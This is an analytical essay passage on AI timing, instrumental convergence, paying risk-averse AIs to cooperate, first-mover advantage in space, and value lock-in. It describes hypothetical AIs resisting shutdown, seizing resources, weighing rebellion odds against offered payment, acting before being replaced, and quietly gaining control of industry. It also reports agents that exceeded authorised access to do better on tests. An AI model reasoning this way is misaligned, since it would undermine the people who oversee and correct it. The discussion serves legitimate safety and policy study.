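| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

For a 20% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best choice is to wait for decades under Binder's rule, which takes the total view, but to launch immediately under Bostrom's person-affecting formula. This difference doesn't require any disagreement about AI. The total view weighs AI risk against the small yearly chance that something else ends civilisation, while the person-affecting view weighs it against ordinary deaths, which are far more frequent.

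Within the person-affecting view, the best launch date also depends on values. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, in the basic model it is best to launch at once. If people discount future years by 3% annually, the optimal wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch at once, and if extra years become somewhat less valuable as lives get longer, the optimal wait becomes 4.4 years.

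Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away. Once it arrives, safety work removes risk at 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% a year. If the risk today is 50%, the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives. If people could also choose how soon AGI arrived, they should often hurry, so that the period of rapid safety progress starts earlier. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that none of this supports a particular policy by itself.

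His constant death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. It implies that 2.5% of people die every year, but 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The average person has around 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that period. With a rate of 0.8%, the same formula lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to about 11 years. The right answer is somewhat shorter, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

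### What the life-expectancy model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper shocking because Bostrom had done so much to make people take extinction seriously. He objects that it counts only the wellbeing of people alive today, even though many of them care about future generations. He also accuses Bostrom of writing a paper that readers will take as a case for speed, while leaving himself room to say that he was only exploring one moral view.

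Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, the diminishing value of extra years can't fully explain their refusal. Someone who cared only about their own lifespan and thought 1,400 more years only 10% better than 40 should still accept a risk of about 9%. A person who refuses a 1% risk must care about something else, such as their children, the survival of humanity or the wrongness of gambling with other people's lives.

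The last of these leads Häggström to demand consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, but it shows why people would vote differently. Those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country can wait decades for better odds.

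Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. He wrote that in the surgery analogy, a utilitarian planner decides when to operate and the patient's own preferences play no part. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament", and he had already written several papers from the opposite point of view. He also argued that governments in practice spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Another commenter pointed out that a government can neglect the future and still care about human extinction.

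The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Its results would change if it included the possibility that an AI or its owners could keep people alive in permanent servitude, which some commenters thought a likely result of getting alignment almost right. AI may not be the only route to longer lives, and Bostrom's tables cover this possibility. In a scenario where AGI already exists and carries a 50% risk, a medical breakthrough that cut the death rate to 0.07% would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 for people who discount the future less. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait, but notes that it has been slow.

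### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

Economists have approached the same choice through consumption. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can use AI for as many years as it likes. While it does, consumption grows by 10% a year and there is a 1% annual chance of extinction. When it stops, both the growth and the danger stop too. The society chooses the number of years T that maximises

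e^(−0.01T) · u(e^(0.1T))

The first factor is the chance of surviving, and u is the value of a year of life at the resulting level of consumption. Jones assumes that a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

The answer then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit. If γ is 2, each doubling brings half the benefit of the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter.

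| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

A society with a γ of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but if the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, it would never use AI. With a γ of 2, getting richer can raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, so it would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, even for infinite wealth.

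Jones finds that society should tolerate a much higher risk if AI also lowers the death rate, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. His model and Bostrom's are more alike than their main conclusions are. In both, the case for taking a large gamble depends mainly on AI's medical benefits, since most people in rich countries already have the things that matter most to them.

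The model assumes that all future growth comes from AI, which makes the gamble look better than it is. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would also raise consumption to 55 times its present level, in about 200 years. For someone who expects humanity to last for millions of years, reaching that level 160 years sooner justifies very little extinction risk. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include growth without AI and the possibility of making AI safer during a pause. In August 2025, after finding an error in his code, he reported that some pauses are optimal after all.

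Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. A rational person in their model would devote substantial resources to reducing extinction risk and in some cases prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

### Growth that shortens a dangerous period

Jones assumes that a society can make itself perfectly safe by stopping technological development, but it can't if dangerous technology already exists. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that in that case the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually above zero, and may be high.

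One argument for faster progress is that it can bring protective technology sooner, so that humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If the present level carries a risk of 0.2% a year and humanity needs another century to reach a safe one, the total risk is about 18%. If progress went twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 50 years and the total risk would be about 9.5%.

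Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a larger share of their income on protection. Risk per year would first rise with technology and then fall. Economists call this pattern a *Kuznets curve*, and some have found it in air pollution.

The argument works best for dangers that persist as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as a standoff between nuclear powers. Much of the risk from a first superintelligence comes instead from taking a particular step. If that step has a 10% chance of killing everyone, reaching it in half the time doesn't make it safer, and rushing could make it worse. Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow for this in an abstract of their 2024 version, which says that acceleration may fail to reduce total risk if it adds enough danger directly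 or if policy is bad enough. That version also concerns an acceleration of all technology alike, whereas AI companies are speeding up one technology much faster than the means of controlling it.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord points to another uncertainty, which is whether faster progress would also bring forward humanity's end. Advancing progress by a year is like skipping the present year and reaching every later stage a year sooner. If something external, such as the stars burning out, will end humanity on a fixed date, humanity gains an extra year at its most advanced stage. If humanity's own technology will end it, progress brings that end forward too, and humanity loses a year.

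Suppose this year is worth 1 and humanity's last year will be worth 1,000. Speeding up progress by one year then gains 999 if outside events fix the date of the end, but loses 1 if the end also comes a year sooner. This seems to favour speed unless haste also raises the chance of an early end, which would lose all the most valuable years. Bostrom assumes a fixed date when he argues that delay wastes stars. Ord thinks people know too little about how humanity will end to be confident that faster progress in general is good, and he would rather work on which technologies come first.

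### The case for speed and the answers to it

Effective accelerationism began online in 2022, partly through the writing of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who then used the name Beff Jezos. Its supporters hold that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, that markets and technology are such systems, and that people should help them grow. Many also trust competition more than they trust any authority that could slow AI down. The physics is no reason to want this growth, since a forest fire also captures energy and spreads. The distrust of central authority is a much better argument, and one Bostrom partly shares. He warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful control apparatus and push the world in a totalitarian direction.

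The most sympathetic argument for building advanced AI sooner is that it could save people from dying of disease. If superintelligence could stop most deaths, about 60 million people would die for each year it was delayed, and the investor Marc Andreessen has called preventing such AI a form of murder. Opponents answer that it would be wrong for a doctor to give every patient in the world an untested drug that could kill them all, even if many were already dying. Narrower AI tools might also provide some of the medical benefits without the danger. It is uncertain how many, and Bostrom expects little effect on death rates at first because treatments have to go through trials and then reach patients worldwide.

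Advanced AI might protect people from other existential risks, for example by countering new bioweapons or helping governments avoid wars. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *AI acceleration*, uses Aschenbrenner and Trammell's work to suggest that going faster may be safer. But the benefit can't be larger than the risk that AI removes. If everything apart from AI carries a 5% risk per century, bringing a perfectly protective AI forward by ten years reduces that risk by about half a percentage point, which doesn't justify even one extra point of AI risk. The argument is stronger if AI has already made the world more dangerous, because a pause could then leave everyone with AI good enough to design bioweapons but not good enough to defend against them.

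Some longtermists also worry that people might never build advanced AI. If settling space depends on it, never building it would lose nearly as much of the future's value as extinction would. Bostrom describes how a short pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Each time the launch date arrives, those in charge are healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, and their successors do the same.

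A pause that halved a 20% risk of extinction would still be worthwhile on the total view if it had less than an 11% chance of becoming permanent. At that threshold, an 89% chance that the pause ends, multiplied by a 90% chance of survival afterwards, is about 80%, the same as the chance of survival without a pause. Competition makes a permanent pause less likely, because any country that resumed work could gain an enormous advantage, whereas nothing could reverse extinction. But a strictly enforced worldwide ban would be harder to reverse than a pause by one company, so the risk of permanence is greatest under the kind of agreement that would make a long delay possible.

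### Slowing down in 2026

The most detailed proposal for a delay is *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. It is subtitled "Plan A" because it describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In this scenario, governments limit AI progress and robot production but come nowhere near stopping them. According to a footnote that one reader quotes, the average person's real wealth still rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is growth of about 70% a year, more than twice the threshold for explosive growth.

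Bostrom's question can be applied to the plan by counting lives. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during the ten extra years. Suppose that a launch in 2030 would have a 20% chance of killing all eight billion people. Suppose also that a successful launch would end almost all deaths immediately, an optimistic assumption that favors launching sooner.

| | Deaths while waiting | Expected deaths from the launch | Total |
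|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2030, 20% risk | None | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Launch in 2040, risk falls by 10% a year | 620 million | 510 million | 1.1 billion |
| Launch in 2040, risk falls by 1% a year | 620 million | 1.3 billion | 2.0 billion |

A person who cares only about people alive today could support a ten-year delay if safety work removed more than about 4% of the remaining risk each year, which is the break-even rate. On the total view, much slower progress on safety would be enough.

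The political questions may be harder than the calculations. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that the plan assumes political leaders will soon see AI and relations with China as a single problem, which few do now. The same reader doubts that a deal with China could last while private companies own the technology. A government would have no reason to make a deal unless it really believed in superintelligence, and if it did, it would be tempted to take over those companies.

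Without such a deal, the leading developer could still slow down by itself until its rivals caught up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends automatically. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. In his model, a pause that long would cover roughly the first and most productive stage of safety work after AGI arrives, which cuts the risk by about 30%, for instance from 20% to 14%. A much longer pause would require the competitors to stop as well.

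AI companies have begun to openly discuss the pace of AI development. Häggström had criticised Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for ending an earlier essay about AI's dangers with "We have no time to lose." In September 2026, Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

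Safety tests improve the timing of an AI launch only if developers act on the results. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers repeatedly test a finished system, which fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. The tests are crude and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the outcome in every scenario he tries, because developers launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures.

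## AI systems that would want the same resources

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to want many of the same things, such as energy, materials, computing power and protection from interference. For example, more energy and materials could help both an AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips. Many kinds of misaligned AI could therefore want the same resources that make a large future valuable to longtermists.

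### Why different goals lead to the same resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do so even without hating people or fearing death, because it can't play chess when switched off and plays better with more computers.

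Omohundro adds in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that if others already hold the resources, an AI has a motive to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The motive to gain resources can also be harmless, since it gives an AI reason to waste less and invent better sources of energy.

Bostrom generalised the argument in *Superintelligence*. Put together, the two versions go roughly like this:

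1. A highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, because skill at finding means doesn't determine which ends to pursue.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and when nobody can switch the AI off or change its goal.
3. A sufficiently capable AI will notice this and act on it unless it has a stronger reason not to.
4. People hold the nearest resources and can switch the AI off.
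5. So a sufficiently capable AI will try to take control from people unless it has a stronger reason not to.

Omohundro's drives work like economic incentives, which an agent can ignore if it is willing to give something up. An AI might have a stronger reason to leave people in charge because it cares about them, because an attempt to take control would probably fail, or because it can get enough of what it wants peacefully. How much is enough depends on its goal.

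### A sure share or a gamble on everything

For some goals, more resources always help. An AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible, for example, could use every galaxy it can reach. But an AI trying to keep one office at 20°C needs a heater. It might also seek a spare heater and a private power station to be more certain of success. Each addition helps less than the last, so even a small risk of punishment could outweigh the benefit.

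For an AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, the cosmic endowment can make rebellion worthwhile even when success is very unlikely. Suppose people offer such an AI all the sunlight that reaches Earth, about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and it gets nothing if it rebels and fails. If success would win it only the Sun, it should rebel whenever its chance of success is above one in two billion. If it could go on to take 10²² stars, which is within Ord's range for the affectable universe, the threshold falls to about one in 10³¹.

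Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources linearly, people have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. They then consider an AI whose value levels off quickly:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars. On this scale, owning everything is worth 1, $100 is worth 0.63 and $500 is worth 0.993. A 50% chance of owning everything is worth 0.5, so the AI would rather have $70 for certain than take that gamble. The size of the universe makes almost no difference to the AI, because it values a thousand dollars almost as much as 20 billion galaxies.

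The AI may also doubt that people will pay. If it puts the chance at 51%, an offer of x dollars has to satisfy 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, which requires about $394. The table applies the same calculation to the linear AI and to one whose value grows with the square root of its resources.

| How value grows with resources | Offer needed if payment is certain | Offer needed if payment is 51% likely |
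|---|---|---|
| In proportion | Over 50% of everything | Over 98% of everything |
| With the square root | Over 25% of everything | Over 96% of everything |
| Levelling off, as in the formula | $70 | $394 |

It therefore doesn't help much if each additional unit of resources is worth only slightly less to the AI than the last. For a deal to take little from people, an amount they can give up has to bring the AI close to the most value it could get from any amount of resources.

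### Paying AI to cooperate

Thornley and MacAskill propose that companies train AI to be *risk-averse in resources*, with a curve roughly like the one in the formula. Developers would still try to give it good goals, with risk aversion as a backup in case they failed. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more, partly as a margin for error and partly because the AI might deserve it. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for superintelligent work.

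The formula describes *constant absolute risk aversion*, which means an agent's attitude to a given gamble stays the same however rich it becomes, so an AI that had saved its wages would be no more willing to gamble on a takeover. But an AI that was too risk-averse might steal $10 it was almost sure to get away with instead of working for a probable $394.

People could also use such deals to pay an AI to reveal that it is misaligned, or to do safety research that makes a takeover harder. If a task would cut its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%, an AI that values resources linearly would want almost 2% of the universe for doing it, but the risk-averse AI would want $1.99. If nobody can evaluate the research yet, developers could promise to pay for it once they can.

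A linear AI with only a 1% chance of taking over would settle for slightly more than 1% of the endowment if it fully trusted people to pay. But that share is about 200 million galaxies, and nobody alive could guarantee delivery. Small payments are easier to trust because developers can build a record of making them. Even so, an AI has good reason to suspect that an offer is fake, because developers control nearly everything it sees and often test it with invented situations. Some writers have suggested letting AI own property and make contracts, or setting up a charitable trust to pay it.

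### Doubts about the deal

The deal works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. If it already has a secure salary worth $800 in total, it will rebel only if it is more than 99.97% sure of winning. A powerful enough superintelligence might be that sure. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit and hope that earlier, weaker systems would help align the later ones.

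In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, one critic argued that risk-averse AI might wait until it was strong enough to win, while bolder AI might attempt a takeover early and fail, which would warn the world. Thornley replied that even the bolder AI would probably need more than a 1% chance of success before it tried, and that this is a large risk to run for a warning. Risk-averse AI could provide evidence more safely. Anyone with access could give it money to donate to a particular charity and see whether it spent the money on something else.

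The critic still thought a failed takeover would convince more people. A company might also respond to such confessions by retraining its models until they stopped accepting deals, which could favour the models that hide their motives best. This seems the most serious practical problem, because commercial pressure would give a company an obvious reason to do it. Other commenters worried that an AI might want something that money can't buy, or be too cautious to trust any deal.

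It is also unclear whether training can produce the right kind of caution. Developers can train AI on small gambles, but they can't offer it a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and then tested it on astronomically large ones. The conference version of the paper reports that the model chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and between 46% and 67% afterwards, depending on the method, so the caution carried over only partly.

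Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to behave as if they had been given a written description of a risk-averse character. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice at least 90% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on example gambles. The two Gemma models showed no such advantage, and the larger one became too cautious. All four also became more inclined toward short-term rewards. Thornley co-authored both studies, which rely largely on hypothetical choices by fairly small models.

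Larger models don't have this kind of caution by default. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) finds that newer models mostly maximise expected value in simple gambles, although Claude Opus 5 is more cautious. Four leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol valued an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at about 8% less than the average payoff of $10 million.

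If that percentage stayed the same at larger stakes, the value the model places on resources would grow roughly as their 0.4 power. It would then value a 50% chance of the universe about as much as a guaranteed 18% of it. This extrapolates a long way from a hypothetical question about money, but it shows how far ordinary caution is from the caution that would make an AI settle for $394.

### How fast growth could shorten the route

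An AI that got rid of people today would soon stop working, because people run the power stations, mines and chip factories it depends on. The industrial explosion would end that dependence, since robots would run and repair the whole supply chain. It could also give whoever controlled the robots an advantage in making weapons.

Suppose AI controls 0.1% of the world's industry, and the part it controls doubles in size every year while the rest grows by 3% a year. AI would control more than half in a little over ten years. If its part doubled only every three years, this would take about 34 years. For most of that period, the legal owners might think their businesses were doing very well.

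Fast growth also gives an AI a reason to wait. A linear AI, like Bostrom's utilitarian, would accept a year's delay for even a slightly better chance of success. But its developers might replace it with a newer model within months, which would give it a reason to act early despite poor odds. A risk-averse AI cares much less about the growth itself, and Thornley and MacAskill expect it to avoid the risky investments that could make it rich.

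### People who maximise

Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion plausibly explains much of why humans rarely try to take over the world. A second mansion is worth less to its owner than the first, and prison is much worse than having no mansion. But someone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives values a second galaxy as much as the first, and so values resources in the same way as the linear AI.

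Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of 10²⁴ expected future lives. At that figure, a plan that was certain to kill a million people but raised the chance of that future by one in a billion would gain 10¹⁵ lives in expectation, a billion times the number it would kill. The head of an AI company could reason the same way. If she thought humanity's chances were one in a million better with her company in the lead than with a rival, that difference would be worth 10¹⁸ lives, and almost any deception or danger to the public would seem small by comparison.

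This is the practical danger of the fanaticism that troubles ethicists. Nobody can estimate a difference of one in a billion in humanity's prospects, and people who try may be biased towards plans that give them more power. That is a strong reason to keep ordinary rules against killing and fraud even when breaking them is calculated to do more good. A longtermist can follow those rules and still use expected value to choose between permissible careers or donations.

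Thornley and MacAskill recommend a similar restriction for AI. Any concern an AI has for welfare should be limited by respect for rules, laws and human instructions, since an AI that cared only about welfare might ignore its instructions and do charitable work instead. Risk aversion could make the problem worse, because an AI as cautious about human welfare as about money might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny chance of a hellish future.

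### How strong the convergence argument is

Today's language models don't fit Omohundro's picture well. They learn to continue text and complete tasks, and they show little sign of pursuing one goal across all their conversations. In 2025 and 2026, some AI agents went beyond the access their developers had authorised, sometimes apparently to do better on a test. This supports a limited version of the argument, that an agent may seek extra access because it helps with a task, but it doesn't show that the agent would keep accumulating resources after the task is finished. This distinction may matter less as companies give agents longer and more open-ended tasks.

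Another objection is that the argument assumes an AI with an insatiable goal, when it should show that training is likely to produce one. Omohundro's robot cares only about chess and never has enough of it, so it wants the world's computers. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, rejects this picture of machines whose goals always justify the means.

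Some researchers argue that training is likely to produce an AI with some goal other than following instructions, because there are so many more such goals. There is roughly one way to want to follow instructions, but countless other goals, such as making paperclips, staples or pens, would also lead an AI to behave well in training so that it could pursue them later. However, we can't infer from the number of possible goals how likely training is to produce each one. Most possible strings of letters are nonsense, for example, but language models still mostly write sentences. Many of these other goals would also be easy to satisfy.

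Recent philosophical work suggests that the convergence is weaker than Bostrom thought. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study how an agent with randomly chosen desires would act. He found that it would tend to protect its desires from change, leave less to chance and keep its options open, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to Bostrom's argument. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for many goals, but it is often impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the argument predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the case that worries longtermists most.

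Even if most AI systems wanted little, the few that wanted more could end up with most of the resources. Whether they would depends partly on what restrains them. The head of a trillion-dollar company is usually less ruthless than a warlord, and commands far more resources, because courts, police and trading partners penalize ruthlessness.

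## First movers, competition for space and permanent lock-in

Courts, police and trading partners can restrain a company or a country only while they are stronger than it is. Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. A misaligned AI could gain one, as could a government, an alliance or a small group whose AI obeys every order.

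### How a small lead grows

When two economies grow by the same percentage every year, the ratio between them never changes. When growth is faster than exponential, the larger economy also grows by a larger percentage, because it has more machines and AI workers to put into further growth. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes each country's output with the equation

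Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Suppose country A starts with an output of 60 and country B with 40, and k is 1/600. A initially grows at 10% a year and B at 6.7%.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
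| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

A does nothing to harm B, which gets richer throughout. The equation makes A's output infinite in year ten, which is impossible in a real economy. But A already has 86% of total output in year nine, when it is growing no faster than Binder's models of a robot economy allow.

A head start can matter even if growth is only exponential, depending on how many doublings fit into it. If robot industry doubles once a year, a country that starts a year before its rival will keep an industry twice as large. If it doubles every month, the same head start will keep the industry 4,096 times as large.

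One objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so a leader needs more than half of world output before it can leave everyone else behind. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A quarter share can't grow eightfold, so the rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

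Leaving the world economy would also be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. But if cutting off trade reduced every country's output by two-thirds, a country that had produced more than half of world output would still produce more than half. If its economy then doubled every year, it would return to its previous output in about 19 months.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model, a single graph of its performance made such systems much easier for others to reproduce. Rivals can also buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign firms build robots in their own countries, such as German firms in Germany. In Forethought's research newsletter *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack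 adds that America's lead of a few months in AI research could vanish overnight if China stole the models. He thinks America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had used AI to seize power might also make the effort. His caution about the spread of technology seems right, because the two-country table doesn't account for one country copying the other's technology.

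Copying helps a latecomer less in space. A country can learn from its rival how to make solar collectors, but it can't use an orbit or an asteroid that the rival already occupies. Factories already in space can expand without launching everything from Earth, and their owners will have had more chances to learn from failures. Collectors close to the Sun can also shade those farther out. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, most of the mining happens in the last four years, so a rival four years behind would have dismantled very little of the planet by the time the leader finished.

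Davidson doesn't know whether this is a race with one winner. A country with 60% of world output would keep its lead without increasing it if it could claim only 60% of the solar system, but it would become dominant if it could claim more than 90%.

### Keeping others out of space

A leader might try to stop its rivals from following. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse estimate the cost of two ways to do this in an article summarised in the same Forethought newsletter.

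*Soft lock-out* means taking scarce assets, such as useful bands of orbits or the best sites on the Moon, so that rivals have to pay more to enter the space industry. By one estimate, this could add $49–73 billion, or 5–7%, to the cost of a roughly $1 trillion presence in space. That would hardly deter a government that thought the solar system was at stake.

*Hard lock-out* means using force. Interceptors in orbit would destroy rockets during the *boost phase*, the few minutes after launch when their engines are burning. Such a system would cost about $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States is already planning a similar missile-defence system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion over the same period. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea to a 1961 Air Force programme and considers Golden Dome more or less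 a revival of Brilliant Pebbles, a design from the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. Neither project produced a working system in orbit, which is a reason to be wary of the cost estimates.

Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* argues that rockets with better shielding could still get through if someone filled low orbits with debris to block launches more cheaply. Rockets now carry little shielding because collisions are so rare, and better shielding would add a large but manageable amount of weight.

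The estimate for hard lock-out assumes that rivals keep using today's fixed launch sites. They could instead launch many rockets at once from many places. They could also attack, jam or hack the interceptors, or threaten war on Earth. Interceptors that can stop a rocket carrying solar panels may also be able to stop one carrying a nuclear warhead, so a nuclear power might see the system as a threat to its deterrent long before anyone used it to close off space. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

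Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse distinguish three outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | About 10% | Power in space mirrors power on Earth |
| Serious | About 85% | Growth in space gives the first mover a big lead, and lock-out adds a little to it, but a rival with enough resources could still catch up |
| Decisive | About 5% | Hard lock-out gives the first mover a decisive strategic advantage |

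They consider the serious outcome likely because industry in space could compound without a blockade. The decisive outcome requires a blockade to hold until industry in space has outgrown the rest of the world, which could take a long time. In the slow scenario for orbital data centres, about four gigawatts go into orbit in 2031. Human power use on Earth is about 4,500 times as large, so power use in orbit would have to double a little over 12 times to match it. If it doubled every year, rivals would have about 12 years to break the blockade, or longer if industry on Earth was growing too, but if it doubled every month, they would have only about a year.

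These probabilities are judgements that depend heavily on how fast industry in space could double. Even so, a 5% chance of one government permanently dominating everyone else is not small. It equals the median probability of catastrophe in the survey of AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite.

Moving first isn't always an advantage, since a follower can avoid the leader's expensive mistakes. In *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas complain that military planners often talk about first movers without defining the term, while assuming that being one is an advantage.

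### How AI could make a regime last

*Lock-in* occurs when values, rules or rulers become very hard to change for an extremely long time. It matters to the longtermist argument because, without it, extinction is the only outcome that clearly lasts. If a regime could fix its values permanently, people could affect the far future by influencing which values it started with.

For an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime's chance of collapse has to stay below about 0.00007% a year, and no human institution comes close to that. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make such stability technically possible for millions and plausibly trillions of years. AI could weaken three of the causes the paper lists for the end of past regimes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and changes in technology or society that favour new values.

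Values are hard to preserve in writing because later readers interpret the words differently. A regime could instead store an AI that understood its founders' values in detail and consult it about new cases. If the AI in daily use began to drift, the regime could replace it with a copy of the stored version. AI officials and soldiers wouldn't grow old or raise children with different values. If one regime ruled the world, no foreign power could overthrow it.

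Error correction would protect the stored copy. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. If the regime keeps three copies and restores each bit to the majority value, an error survives only when the same bit flips in at least two copies. The chance of that is about three in a trillion for each bit, and with five copies it falls to about one in 10¹⁷. As Finnveden notes, error correction doesn't help if the hardware decays, because a hard drive that loses its magnetism loses every bit. The regime would therefore have to keep moving its data to new hardware, which it could do as long as it controlled some industry.

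Holden Karnofsky's case that this could be the most important century relies partly on lock-in, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls it one of the weakest points in the series and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". One difficulty is that keeping values intact is easier than applying them. An AI from 2040 restarted in the year 1,000,000 would face questions its founders never imagined. It would have to learn a great deal to answer them, which might change its values. It might also lose to rivals that were free to adapt. Lock-in is therefore much more plausible for a regime with no rivals, so it matters whether a first mover could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

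Some lock-in would be good, such as a permanent end to slavery. But if the rulers of 1700 had been able to fix their values forever, they would have made slavery permanent.

### The long reflection

The *long reflection* is a proposal for avoiding that mistake. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then spend a long time working out what is worth doing, and only then make irreversible choices such as how to settle the stars. When William MacAskill introduced the idea in 2018, he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million.

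Spending 10,000 years on reflection before expanding into space would put hardly any galaxies out of reach, but with an existential risk of 1% a century, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving that long. The reflection therefore makes sense only once the risk is very low.

Some longtermists now think that AI could complete the process in weeks or months. Stefan Torges argues in the Forethought newsletter that this confuses learning facts with changing what one values. Suppose an AI simulates a wiser version of a woman and tells her that, after enough thought, she would care only about making as many copies as possible of a certain crystal. She still doesn't care about crystals, because she hasn't had the experiences that would change her mind. She could let the AI act on her future values, but she would have to make that decision herself. Torges allows for an exception if moral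 truths exist and grasping them is enough to motivate people.

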